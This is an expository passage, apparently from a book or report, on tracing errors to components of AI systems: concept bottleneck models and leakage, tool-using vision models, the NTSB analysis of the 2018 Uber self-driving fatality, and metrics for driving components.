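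Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeV*, tested this with questions about small objects in large photographs. They took the questions that two such systems had answered correctly and used another AI model to check whether any of the crops showed an object the question asked about. At least one crop did for 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43% of Pixel-Reasoner's.

Hou and colleagues then trained their own system, CodeV, with rewards for useful crops as well as correct answers. CodeV matched DeepEyes's accuracy of 84.8%, but it gave a correct answer with a relevant crop on 68.0% of all questions, compared with 49.7% for DeepEyes.

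A relevant crop may still have no influence on the answer, so they also corrupted the crops, for example by replacing them with random noise. Pixel-Reasoner changed its answer in at most 4.2% of cases and DeepEyes in at most 5.8%. CodeV changed its answer in 8.0% to 9.6% of cases, although its written reasoning changed in about 80% or more. CodeV often switched to another way of answering, which makes it more robust but means that a bad crop is seldom enough to explain a wrong answer.

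Other tools can have too much influence. *ToolGate* (2026) describes an experiment with photographs in which a particular object was present. With a correct detector report, the model's probability of saying that the object was visible was close to 1. It fell to 0.142 when the researchers inserted a false report that the detector had found no such object. Instructing the model to distrust reports that contradicted the picture raised the probability only to 0.461. Here the interface is a good place to look for the fault, because correcting one line of text would restore the right answer.

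*VisualCoding* (2026) stores programs that worked on training examples, each with a test for recognizing the questions on which it is reliable, and uses a program's answer only if the new question passes that test. *Vis2State* (2026) has the model write an explicit description of a visual puzzle before running code on it. The paper groups the errors that the same model made without tools and checks how many of each kind the new method corrected. The method corrected misreadings of the picture and misunderstandings of the puzzle's rule less often than other kinds of error. Code can apply a rule reliably, but the model still has to read the picture and work out the rule.

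## Models that predict named concepts before the answer

One part of a concept bottleneck model predicts a fixed list of named concepts from the input, and a second part predicts the answer from those concepts alone. The model takes the same two steps every time, unlike a module network, which assembles a different program for each question.

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues named the design and tried it on two tasks. For knee x-rays, the model estimates ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, then grades the severity of arthritis. For photographs of birds, it estimates 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, then picks one of 200 species.

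Like the tissue map in the Moorfields system, the concepts are an intermediate output that a specialist can check. Someone who disagrees with a concept's predicted value can overwrite that one number and see how the answer changes, so a substitution test takes seconds.

### Three ways to train the two parts

In independent training, the first part learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the answer from the true concepts that people have recorded. In sequential training, the second part learns from the first part's predictions instead, including its mistakes. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimizing

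error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

λ sets how much weight training gives to predicting the concepts correctly. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary end-to-end model, and its intermediate values need not correspond to the named concepts.

| Training | Error in arthritis grade (scale of 0 to 3) | Wrong species |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
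| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| End-to-end | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck models were no less accurate than the end-to-end model on the x-rays and slightly less accurate on the birds. Koh and colleagues then pasted the birds onto new backgrounds and changed which backgrounds went with which species between training and testing. In that test, the end-to-end model got 62.7% of species wrong, and the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. These results concern only accuracy. How the two parts are trained also affects how easy it is to find faults, because a second part that learns from predicted concepts can adapt to the first part's mistakes, and training the parts jointly can change what the concept values mean.

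### Correcting one concept

Suppose a model decides whether a bird is a red-winged blackbird from two concepts, each predicted as a probability. The second part computes

score = 4 × (red wing patch) + 2 × (black body) − 3

and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For one photograph, the first part returns 0.2 for the red patch and 0.9 for the black body. The score is 0.8 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.4, which gives a probability of 0.40, so the model answers "no". A birdwatcher notices a red patch half hidden by a branch and changes 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 2.8 and the probability to 0.94, and the answer becomes "yes".

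If the bird really is a red-winged blackbird, the first part of the model misread the wing, and the rest would have answered correctly with the right value. The second part may also be flawed, because the original values would have given a score of 1.6 and the right answer if the formula had subtracted 1 instead of 3. Anyone can check the wing in the photograph, but judging whether 3 is too much to subtract requires results from many other birds. If the answer had stayed wrong with both concepts corrected, the fault would lie in the second part or in the list of concepts, which may lack one needed to recognize this species.

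Koh and colleagues ran this test on a large scale, using recorded concept values as the corrections. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3, so a good part of the error came from mispredicting those two concepts. The independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction and the most accurate after all ten, as expected, since its second part had learned from true concepts. A joint model with λ set to 0.01 became slightly worse when it received the true values.

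Corrections also helped less when the second part was a simple linear formula instead of a small neural network, although both versions were about equally accurate on concepts and grades before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why, but concluded that the accuracy of the concepts and answers is not enough to predict how well corrections will work.

They acknowledge that their results for birds are optimistic. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, so a "corrected" wing colour describes the species rather than the individual bird and hints at the answer.

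### How a concept can carry the answer

Suppose two equally common bird species, A and B, both lack red wings. B's wings are a warm brown, so the first part of the model gives "red wings" a probability of 0.3 for every B and 0.1 for every A. Both values are below 0.5, so the model is always right about the concept. But the second part can learn to answer "B" whenever the value is above 0.2. It will then identify every bird correctly, even though having red wings doesn't distinguish the two species.

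This is leakage, which also let the find module in a question-answering network do the filter module's job. Suppose someone confirms that a B has no red on its wings and replaces 0.3 with the true value, 0. The model then changes its answer to A, because the accurate correction erased the information that the second part had been using. An investigator who saw only the result might conclude that the original value was better.

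*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reports the same effect with handwritten digits. The model predicted the probability that a digit was a 4 and the probability that it was a 5, then used only those two numbers to decide whether the digit was odd or even. The data contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer to both questions was always "no", and a model given those correct answers could do no better than a coin toss. This model was right 69% of the time, because its probabilities reflected how much each digit resembled a 4 or a 5, and that resemblance helped to identify the digit. The researchers had trained the part that predicted these probabilities beforehand, so its training did not reward it for helping with the final answer.

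Missing concepts make leakage worse. In another test, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent facts were true, but the concept list covered only two of them. The jointly trained model scored 0.999 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a network given the true values of the two concepts scored 0.875.

One remedy is to round each probability to 0 or 1 before passing it on, but this does not always work. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding lowered accuracy on artificial data to about 50%, the right level for concepts that had nothing to do with the answer. However, Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of rounded, meaningless concepts can together convey a surprising amount about the input.

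Another remedy is to limit which concepts can affect which answers. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does this for photographs of clothing. Only the concept "tops" leads to the answer "T-shirt", so anyone investigating a wrong "T-shirt" has one concept to check. However, "tops" also leads to "pullover" and "shirt", so the concept alone cannot separate the three. The model can use an extra channel of unnamed information to choose between them, which nobody can check in the same way.

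### Measuring leakage

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures using mutual information and entropy. The mutual information I(a, b) is the amount that knowing a reduces uncertainty about b, and the entropy H(b) is the total uncertainty about b.

Concept-task leakage is the extra information about the answer in a predicted concept, compared with the true one:

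max(0, [I(predicted concept, answer) − I(true concept, answer)] / H(answer))

With species A and B, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species, the predicted value gives 1 bit, and the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The leakage is therefore (1 − 0) / 1 = 1, the maximum.

Interconcept leakage is the extra information that predicted concepts contain about each other. For concepts i and j it is

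max(0, I(predicted i, predicted j) / √(H(predicted i) × H(predicted j)) − I(true i, true j) / √(H(true i) × H(true j)))

The formula subtracts overlap that reflects real correlations, such as birds with webbed feet often having flat bills. The remaining overlap would include, for example, a wing-colour value that rises with a hooked beak more than any real correlation between the two traits would explain.

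Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler measure, the model's accuracy minus that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. This surplus is 50 percentage points for species A and B, and 19 for the digits. The measure is easy to understand, but on real data nobody knows exactly how accurate the best possible predictor would be. It can also miss leakage in a model that mispredicts many concepts and uses leaked information to compensate, because the model's accuracy may never exceed the best possible predictor's. A surplus also doesn't indicate leakage in this sense if the designers deliberately added a channel for other information.

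Parisini and colleagues compared two models that identified every concept and every answer correctly on a set of artificial images. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. With these, one was as accurate as a model trained to predict answers from true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate. Only the first used the concepts as their names imply, although both had perfect interface accuracy.

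Across eight datasets, the correlation between concept-task leakage and this kind of loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Concept-task leakage is therefore a useful warning sign, but it does not predict the loss precisely. Interconcept leakage usually had a weaker correlation with the loss.

Parisini and colleagues also give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts, so the model may encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. If a doctor then corrects that value, the recommendation may change for reasons unrelated to aggressiveness.

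They argue that leakage must have occurred if corrections make answers worse, but that good results after corrections do not rule it out. The first claim is too strong for concepts measured on a scale. Errors in the two parts can offset each other, so correcting only one can make the answer worse even when the predicted value contains no extra information.

### The dispute over whether leakage does harm

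Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute the problem to how these models are trained. Training pushes each concept's value to predict the concept but does not penalize it for containing other information, so in principle one value could encode the whole image. They propose a penalty that makes each value predictable from its concept alone, so that two birds with the same wing colour receive nearly the same value even if they differ in other ways.

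They tested the penalty on a task where models had to name the shape of an object in an image, and they left a relevant factor off the list of concepts. Every model identified the listed concepts perfectly. The standard bottleneck model named 99.9% of the shapes correctly, and the version with the strictest penalty named 24.9%. Most of the standard model's success therefore came from information that its concepts were not supposed to carry. On bird photographs, the penalty reduced accuracy less, from 77.6% to 73.5%.

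Those figures measure how much accuracy depended on leakage, but the correction tests are more relevant to finding errors. Standard models sometimes made more mistakes as the researchers corrected more concepts, while models with the penalty improved. On a set of animal photographs, where none of the models leaked much, corrections worked about equally well for all of them.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage can ruin corrections but argues that it doesn't have to. Lists of concepts for real tasks are nearly always incomplete, so a model that can use only those concepts will often be inaccurate. The paper therefore proposes "benign leakage", which requires the model to keep whatever information about the answer the concepts lack, and to store the information about each concept in the value that a person would change to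 correct it.

Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by adding a term to the training objective that measures the error in the answer when every concept has its true value. One experiment with only 22 bird concepts compared a leak-free, independently trained model with a hybrid that had the same concepts plus 500 unnamed values that could carry any information.

| Measure | Leak-free model | Hybrid with the added term |
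|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (50% is guessing) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Five largest weights shared with a leak-free model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

The hybrid also improved when it received corrections. For each species, its five largest weights were almost the same as the leak-free model's. They were about as similar as those of two leak-free models trained from different random starts. Without the added term, the overlap was only 2.01 out of five.

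Espinosa Zarlenga argues that many claims against leakage are unfalsifiable, because critics who call leaky models less interpretable seldom define interpretability measurably. The hybrid model also does well on the usual proxies for interpretability. When the list of concepts is incomplete, even a leak-free model cannot fully explain how to reach the right answer.

This is a fair objection to vague claims about interpretability, but we can test the narrower question of whether someone can tell which part of a model caused a wrong answer. If the leak-free model gets all 22 concepts right but the answer wrong, the cause must be the second part or a concept missing from the list. With the hybrid, the cause could also be one of 500 values that nobody can read, and the gain of 26 percentage points suggests that these values matter a great deal. The shared weights do not settle how much these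 values matter, because 500 small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The experiment shows that a leaky model can be accurate and respond well to corrections, which is useful, but it does not show that the model's errors are easy to trace.

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that leakage about the answer can be useful when concepts are missing, if it is well controlled, but that leakage between concepts is always undesirable.

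Later in 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that the two conditions for benign leakage do not make corrections safe. For any chosen amount, they can construct a case that meets one condition exactly and the other as closely as desired, but in which correcting the concepts increases the expected error by more than that amount. The second part has learned how concept values and unnamed values normally occur together. A correction changes the concept but not the unnamed values, which can create a combination that the second part handles badly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already conceded that the conditions guarantee nothing without a suitable second part, so the proof mainly makes that point more precise.

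Verghese and colleagues tested what happens when someone corrects only some of the concepts, since few users would check a hundred attributes of one bird. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts as the average error afterwards minus the average error before. They built 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, trained hybrid models on each, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders.

With Espinosa Zarlenga's added term, correcting all 50 concepts reduced the error on average. But in 91.2% of the orders in which the concepts were corrected, the error rose above its starting level at some point. Verghese and colleagues then added a penalty for any single correction that increased the error, which lowered this share to 51.4%. Species accuracy was about 78% with or without either term. Corrections did more harm when the list of concepts left more of the answer unexplained.

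The 91.2% overstates the problem because it counts any increase in error, however slight. With Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone, the largest increase as concepts were corrected averaged 0.0054, and with the penalty it averaged 0.0004. Correcting every concept in a model trained with neither term increased the error by 0.0198. But even a small increase can mislead someone who tests concepts one at a time. If correcting a concept to its true value makes the answer worse, they may conclude that the concept was not the problem.

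### Tests where the true rule is known

With real photographs, researchers rarely know how the concepts determine the answer, so they can't easily tell a bad list of concepts from a bad model. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing the rule that links concepts to answers. In one of their tasks, models sort cartoon robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" according to the robots' body parts.

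With the right list of seven concepts, a standard bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate before any corrections and 92.0% accurate after every concept was corrected. An end-to-end model was 88% accurate. The researchers then used a flawed list, like one people might write after seeing only six of the ten foot designs. With that list, the bottleneck model was only 85.7% accurate after every concept was corrected.

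Skirzyński and colleagues knew what the concept list was missing, so they could test whether the omission caused the model's errors. With every listed concept corrected, the model was right about 77% of the robots with unlisted feet and 92% of the others. With the right list, it was right about 91% and 93%. This is strong evidence that the errors came from the incomplete list, but the researchers could find this because they already knew the rule. Someone reading the model's concepts for a robot with unlisted feet would have found only that every listed foot design was correctly marked "absent".

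Three newer designs that let extra information bypass the concepts did not make up for the gap. One encoded the shape of the unfamiliar feet, which a separate classifier could recover with 99% accuracy, but the model made little use of it.

The researchers also tried labelling the concepts automatically with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Replacing the standard model's concept predictions with the true values cut its accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%. To find out why, they gave the model its own predictions, rounded to "yes" or "no". Rounding didn't change whether any concept was predicted to be present, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount. The model had relied on the exact probabilities, just as the imaginary model did with species A and B. The rounding test doesn't require true concept values, so engineers could use it on real data to look for leakage. Skirzyński and colleagues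 also saw corrections reduce accuracy on two real datasets.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the corrector gets wrong. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Across both the right and flawed concept lists, the expert's answers produced 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's produced only 11%. With the right list alone, the language model's answers made the standard bottleneck model slightly less accurate. The language model was guessing about whether robots had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

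The model's knee detector was also no better than chance. When the researchers made the second part of the model ignore knees, accuracy before corrections rose because the useless knee predictions no longer affected the answer. But correcting all the concepts then added only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with about 8 before, and the final accuracy was lower. An engineer who looked only at uncorrected accuracy would have approved the change, even though it made corrections less effective.

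A second task, checking completed Sudoku boards, tests how much human work a model can save. The concepts are whether each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks is valid, and a model may leave a board to a human when its confidence is low. At a target of 99% accuracy, the standard bottleneck model could decide 79.8% of clearly printed boards without a human, and the end-to-end model 2.6%. But even if a model gets each concept wrong only 1% of the time, independently of the others, it makes at least one concept error on about 24% of boards (1 − 0.99²⁷). At a 3% error rate, the figure is 56%. The task shows a large practical benefit from splitting, but it doesn't test whether anyone can find a fault in the model.

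### Removing a concept and retraining

Correcting a concept fixes one answer, but the model may make the same mistake on the next photograph. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tried to repair the model itself. They used Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a misleading clue because waterbirds usually appear against water and landbirds against land. Six people reviewed each model's concepts and marked those that seemed irrelevant to the bird.

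One model, PIP-Net, has 100 to 200 concepts, shown as patches of photographs. The other, Post-hoc CBM, has roughly 10 to 30, labeled with words such as "beach" and "forest". The table gives each model's accuracy on the group it classified least accurately, such as waterbirds on land.

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the marked concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
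| Remove them and retrain as usual | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

Removing the concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but made Post-hoc CBM much worse, probably because Post-hoc CBM had few other concepts to use. After ordinary retraining, the fault returned through different concepts. Post-hoc CBM began to use "water" to predict waterbirds and "bamboo" to predict landbirds.

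CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's method, uses the marked concepts to change the training data. It first records how strongly each concept appears in every training photograph. It then trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairings of background and bird from randomly shuffled ones. Each photograph gets a weight of p / (1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the photograph came from the shuffled set. A waterbird on grass might have a p of 0.8 and a weight of 4, and one on a beach a p of 0.2 and a weight of 0.25. The method also blends unwanted backgrounds, such as bamboo, into some of the typical photographs. The model then learns mostly from photographs in which the background doesn't help identify the bird.

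In this experiment, people read the concepts, identified a real weakness, and supplied information that improved the model. The task was easier than most debugging, though, because the researchers had chosen data with a known flaw and told the participants to look for misleading concepts. The results for Post-hoc CBM also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points across the six people's sessions. After the best repairs, it still misclassified almost half of the birds in its worst group.

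## A fatal driverless-car crash traced through the software

Unlike Enouen and Galhotra's participants, who knew what kind of flaw to look for, accident investigators start with only the failure. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with its experimental driving software. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

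The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the software's record of the drive to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. It published the reconstruction in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

### From the sensors to the brakes

The software worked in stages, with readable values passing between them:

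- Perception combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It labelled each detected object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown.
- Tracking followed each object over time and calculated its speed and direction.
- Path prediction estimated where the object would go next, using its earlier positions and a "goal" that depended on its label. For example, a vehicle's usual goal was to continue along its lane.
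- Planning changed the car's speed or steering if an object's predicted path crossed the car's own.
- Emergency rules limited how hard the car could brake, and when.

Some of the rules joining these stages mattered a great deal. When an object's label changed, the software predicted its path without using any of its earlier positions. The software assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and disregarded them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could project their path from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians.

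Suppose a person is 6 metres to the left of the car's path and, one second later, 4.6 metres away. At 1.4 metres per second, the person will reach the car's path in about 3.3 seconds. If the label changes and the software drops the first position, it has only one position left. It can't calculate a speed from one position, so it predicts that the person will stay still.

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, it first suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but no alert sounded.

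If the car could still avoid the collision within those limits after the delay, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. Uber had added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

### The last six seconds

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Car's response |
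|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around the object |
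| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Can no longer steer around it, suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Radar first detected the woman when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away and travelling at 44 mph. The software took another 4.4 seconds to recognize an emergency. It never labelled her as a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it lost the evidence that she was moving across the road.

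The lost history can't have been the only fault. The software labeled her a "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, so for about a second it had a growing record of her movement. It still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, consistent with the usual goal for a bicycle.

Removing the one-second delay alone would not have prevented the crash either. With braking that builds up at 5 metres per second cubed, the car would have needed 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the software's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, and only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time, it would have slowed by roughly ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second, or 8 mph.

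Harder braking might still have saved her. Volvo simulated how the car's factory-fitted emergency braking system would have responded to 20 variations of her movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car slowed enough for her to get out of the way, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph.

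This system was off because Uber's design disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the car's brake module could not prioritize one command over another when they conflicted. Both systems could work alone, but the engineers had not worked out how to run them together.

### What the record established

The record shows that the car's sensors detected the woman more than three seconds before she became visible in its video, and that they reported no faults. Without the intermediate outputs, investigators could easily have concluded that the sensors detected her too late, because the video shows her only in about the last two seconds before impact.

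Before it hit her, the car also slowed from 44 to 39 mph because its route included a right turn at the next intersection. The software had planned that deceleration 3.6 seconds before impact, though it looks like a late reaction to her.

Measuring detection accuracy would not have revealed the most important faults, because the software detected the woman early. Measuring label accuracy would have revealed the wrong labels, but not what happened when the labels changed. Suppose two classifiers each label a pedestrian correctly in eight frames out of ten. One is wrong in the first two frames, so path prediction then gets eight positions in a row. The other is wrong in the fourth and eighth frames, so path prediction never gets more than three in a row. Their accuracy is the same, but the second is far more dangerous under Uber's rule. This is another case of entanglement, because the harm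 from a labelling error depended on the next component.

The software had no goal for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which was a faulty design assumption. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met such pedestrians, and Uber's training prepared operators for them. The software could mishandle this situation without any component malfunctioning.

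The record is less clear about why the labels were wrong. The NTSB says the software did not label the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. But the NTSB describes crosswalks as affecting how the software predicts a pedestrian's path, and does not explain how they would affect recognition. Investigators could find the wrong label in the readable outputs, but those outputs did not show what had caused it.

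Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to account for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber then kept Volvo's emergency braking on, after changing its own radars' frequency and working with Volvo on which system's braking commands should take priority.

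The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a test in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. The new version labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact, early enough to prevent the crash.

This is good evidence that the new software could handle this crash, though Uber ran the test itself. The test can't show how much each repair contributed, because the new version included several other changes and labelled the woman correctly. A substitution test could have helped, such as giving the old software the label "pedestrian" from the first detection and changing nothing else.

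Removing the delay also carried a risk, because it was meant to compensate for false alarms from earlier stages. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without it, but by then the company was testing at no more than 25 mph. The car in Tempe had been allowed to drive at up to 45 mph.

### Human and organisational causes

The software faults explain why the car did not stop itself, but the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because of distraction by a personal phone. The operator spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone. The last glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

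The NTSB also cited Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. The NTSB also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

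These causes are separate from the software faults but made them more dangerous. The emergency rules relied on the operator to act during the one-second delay, but the alert sounded only after the delay had ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

### Whether component scores predict driving

One crash can't show how often a component's accuracy is a poor guide to the whole system's performance, but researchers can study this by trying many versions of one component in the same simulated car.

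Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did this with 16 lidar detectors in CARLA, a driving simulator. They tested each detector with the same tracking, planning and control on 36 busy routes of about 1.5 kilometres. The driving score combined the proportion of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

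Average precision, the standard detection score, had a correlation of 0.805 with the driving score, slightly lower than the nuScenes Detection Score's 0.852. The nuScenes score counts a detection as correct if its centre is close enough to the object's true centre, and also includes errors in size, direction and speed. Both had correlations of about 0.90 with the number of collisions (the paper gives all correlations without their signs). Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but made it a worse guide to the driving score, because the weighted version favoured cautious cars that completed less of the route.

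Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed an alternative that scores a detector by how much its errors change the car's planned path. When its result for a scene differed from that of standard scores, people agreed with the new measure 79% of the time. Schreier and colleagues tested two simpler measures, which compared the path planned from the detected objects with the path planned from the true ones. This comparison resembles a substitution test, but the two measures' correlations with the driving score were only 0.784 and 0.703.

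These results make detection scores a reasonable way to choose between detectors, especially since calculating them took about four minutes, while a full driving test took three days. However, half of the 16 detectors were less-trained versions of the other half, and a strong correlation is easier to get when quality varies widely. All the tests also used the same planner, and a different planner might depend on different information.

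The results were very different for trajectory predictors, the components that estimate where other road users will go. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors with two planners, using 50 simulated scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. They measured error as the average distance between predicted and actual positions, and rated driving on safety, speed and smoothness.

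Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between prediction error on stored data and driving performance. With the more sophisticated of their two planners, predictors with larger errors tended to go with better driving, though this could have been chance. When they measured the errors while each predictor was helping to drive the car, smaller errors went with better driving. Judging from their figures, the correlation between error and driving performance changed from about 0 to −0.77 with the simple planner, and from about 0.65 to −0.51 with the more sophisticated one.

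Offline and online testing differ because a car's behaviour affects everyone around it. If a predictor makes the car brake early, the driver behind may brake too, creating a situation that isn't in the stored data. The same mismatch affects other learned components.

This may also explain why the two studies seem to disagree. Schreier and colleagues calculated their detection scores from the same simulated drives they used to judge the driving, so each detector's score reflected the situations it had helped create. Detection may also be less sensitive to the problem, since a detector has to find a nearby car but not predict how it will react.

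The software's processing speed also mattered. The table shows driving performance with the more sophisticated planner in real time and with the simulation slowed about thirtyfold to give the software more time to compute.

| Predictor | Time per prediction | Driving in real time | Driving with more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| LSTM | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
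| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

The constant-velocity predictor assumes that everyone will keep moving as they are now. In real time, it beat every other predictor, including neural networks that use maps and interactions between road users. With more computing time, the LSTM, a small neural network, did slightly better. A component can therefore make the whole system worse by being slow, and an accuracy score does not measure speed.

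Scores for complete driving models can mislead in similar ways. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods' published results on stored data with their results in a simulator that responds to the car. The overall scores ranked the methods similarly (rank correlation 0.90), but the correlation was only 0.45 for the collision part of the stored-data score. *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one driving model and found that versions with better collision scores on stored data tended to drive worse in the simulator. A likely reason is that the recorded road users could not react to the car.

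### Modular and end-to-end driving

Tesla used to build its driving software from separate parts because that was "so much easier to debug", according to its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Tesla now trains a single network to go from sensor data to driving decisions. In the same article, Elluswamy says Tesla switched because human values are difficult to write into code.

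The Tempe crash supports part of this argument. Uber's programmers had to decide in advance what goals a road user could have, and they left out a common one. The Tesla news site Teslarati reports a similar example from Elluswamy, who said it is hard to write rules for judging whether an animal on the road intends to cross or stay put. An end-to-end model can learn such patterns from examples, without anyone listing them. But it can also fail to learn them, and engineers would then have no written rule to find and correct.

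Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has also moved away from many small modules. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that approach "modular spaghetti" and says it becomes impossible to maintain at scale. The company still rejects what it calls pure end-to-end systems, because their decisions are hard to understand. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that such systems had not met the company's safety standard. Axios notes that Waymo has a commercial interest in the standards it recommends, since they favour a company with years of testing.

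A model trained end to end can still have separate parts and readable outputs, so the choice is less stark than these statements suggest. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with large components that are trained together. The components exchange embeddings, which are lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and a map of the road. Engineers can check these outputs, for example by testing whether the model found every object they know was in a scene.

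Such a check can show that the model missed a pedestrian. It is weaker evidence about why the car chose a particular path, because the component that makes the final choice also receives embeddings, which nobody can read. The hybrid concept models have the same problem. Uber's software predicted the woman's path using written rules based on recorded labels and positions, so investigators could work out why each change of label had made her appear stationary.

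Waymo also uses a separate system to check each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws before the car follows it. This could stop a dangerous manoeuvre even if nobody knows which component caused it. Waymo's two posts do not report how often the check catches errors, or whether the readable outputs help engineers find faults faster.

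## Climate models and the dispute over where their errors come from

A trajectory predictor in a driverless car affects the traffic it predicts. Similarly, almost every component of a climate model affects the others repeatedly during a run. Climate scientists still often trace errors to particular components, and philosophers have argued for more than a decade about how far they can succeed.

The models in dispute are general circulation models, which simulate the movement of air, water and heat around the planet. They divide the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and use physical laws to calculate how conditions in each box change over time. Separate components simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice, and exchange heat and water with each other. A modern model has more than a million lines of code. According to Yale Climate Connections' *Why imperfect climate models are more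 helpful than you think* (2025), no single scientist fully understands it.

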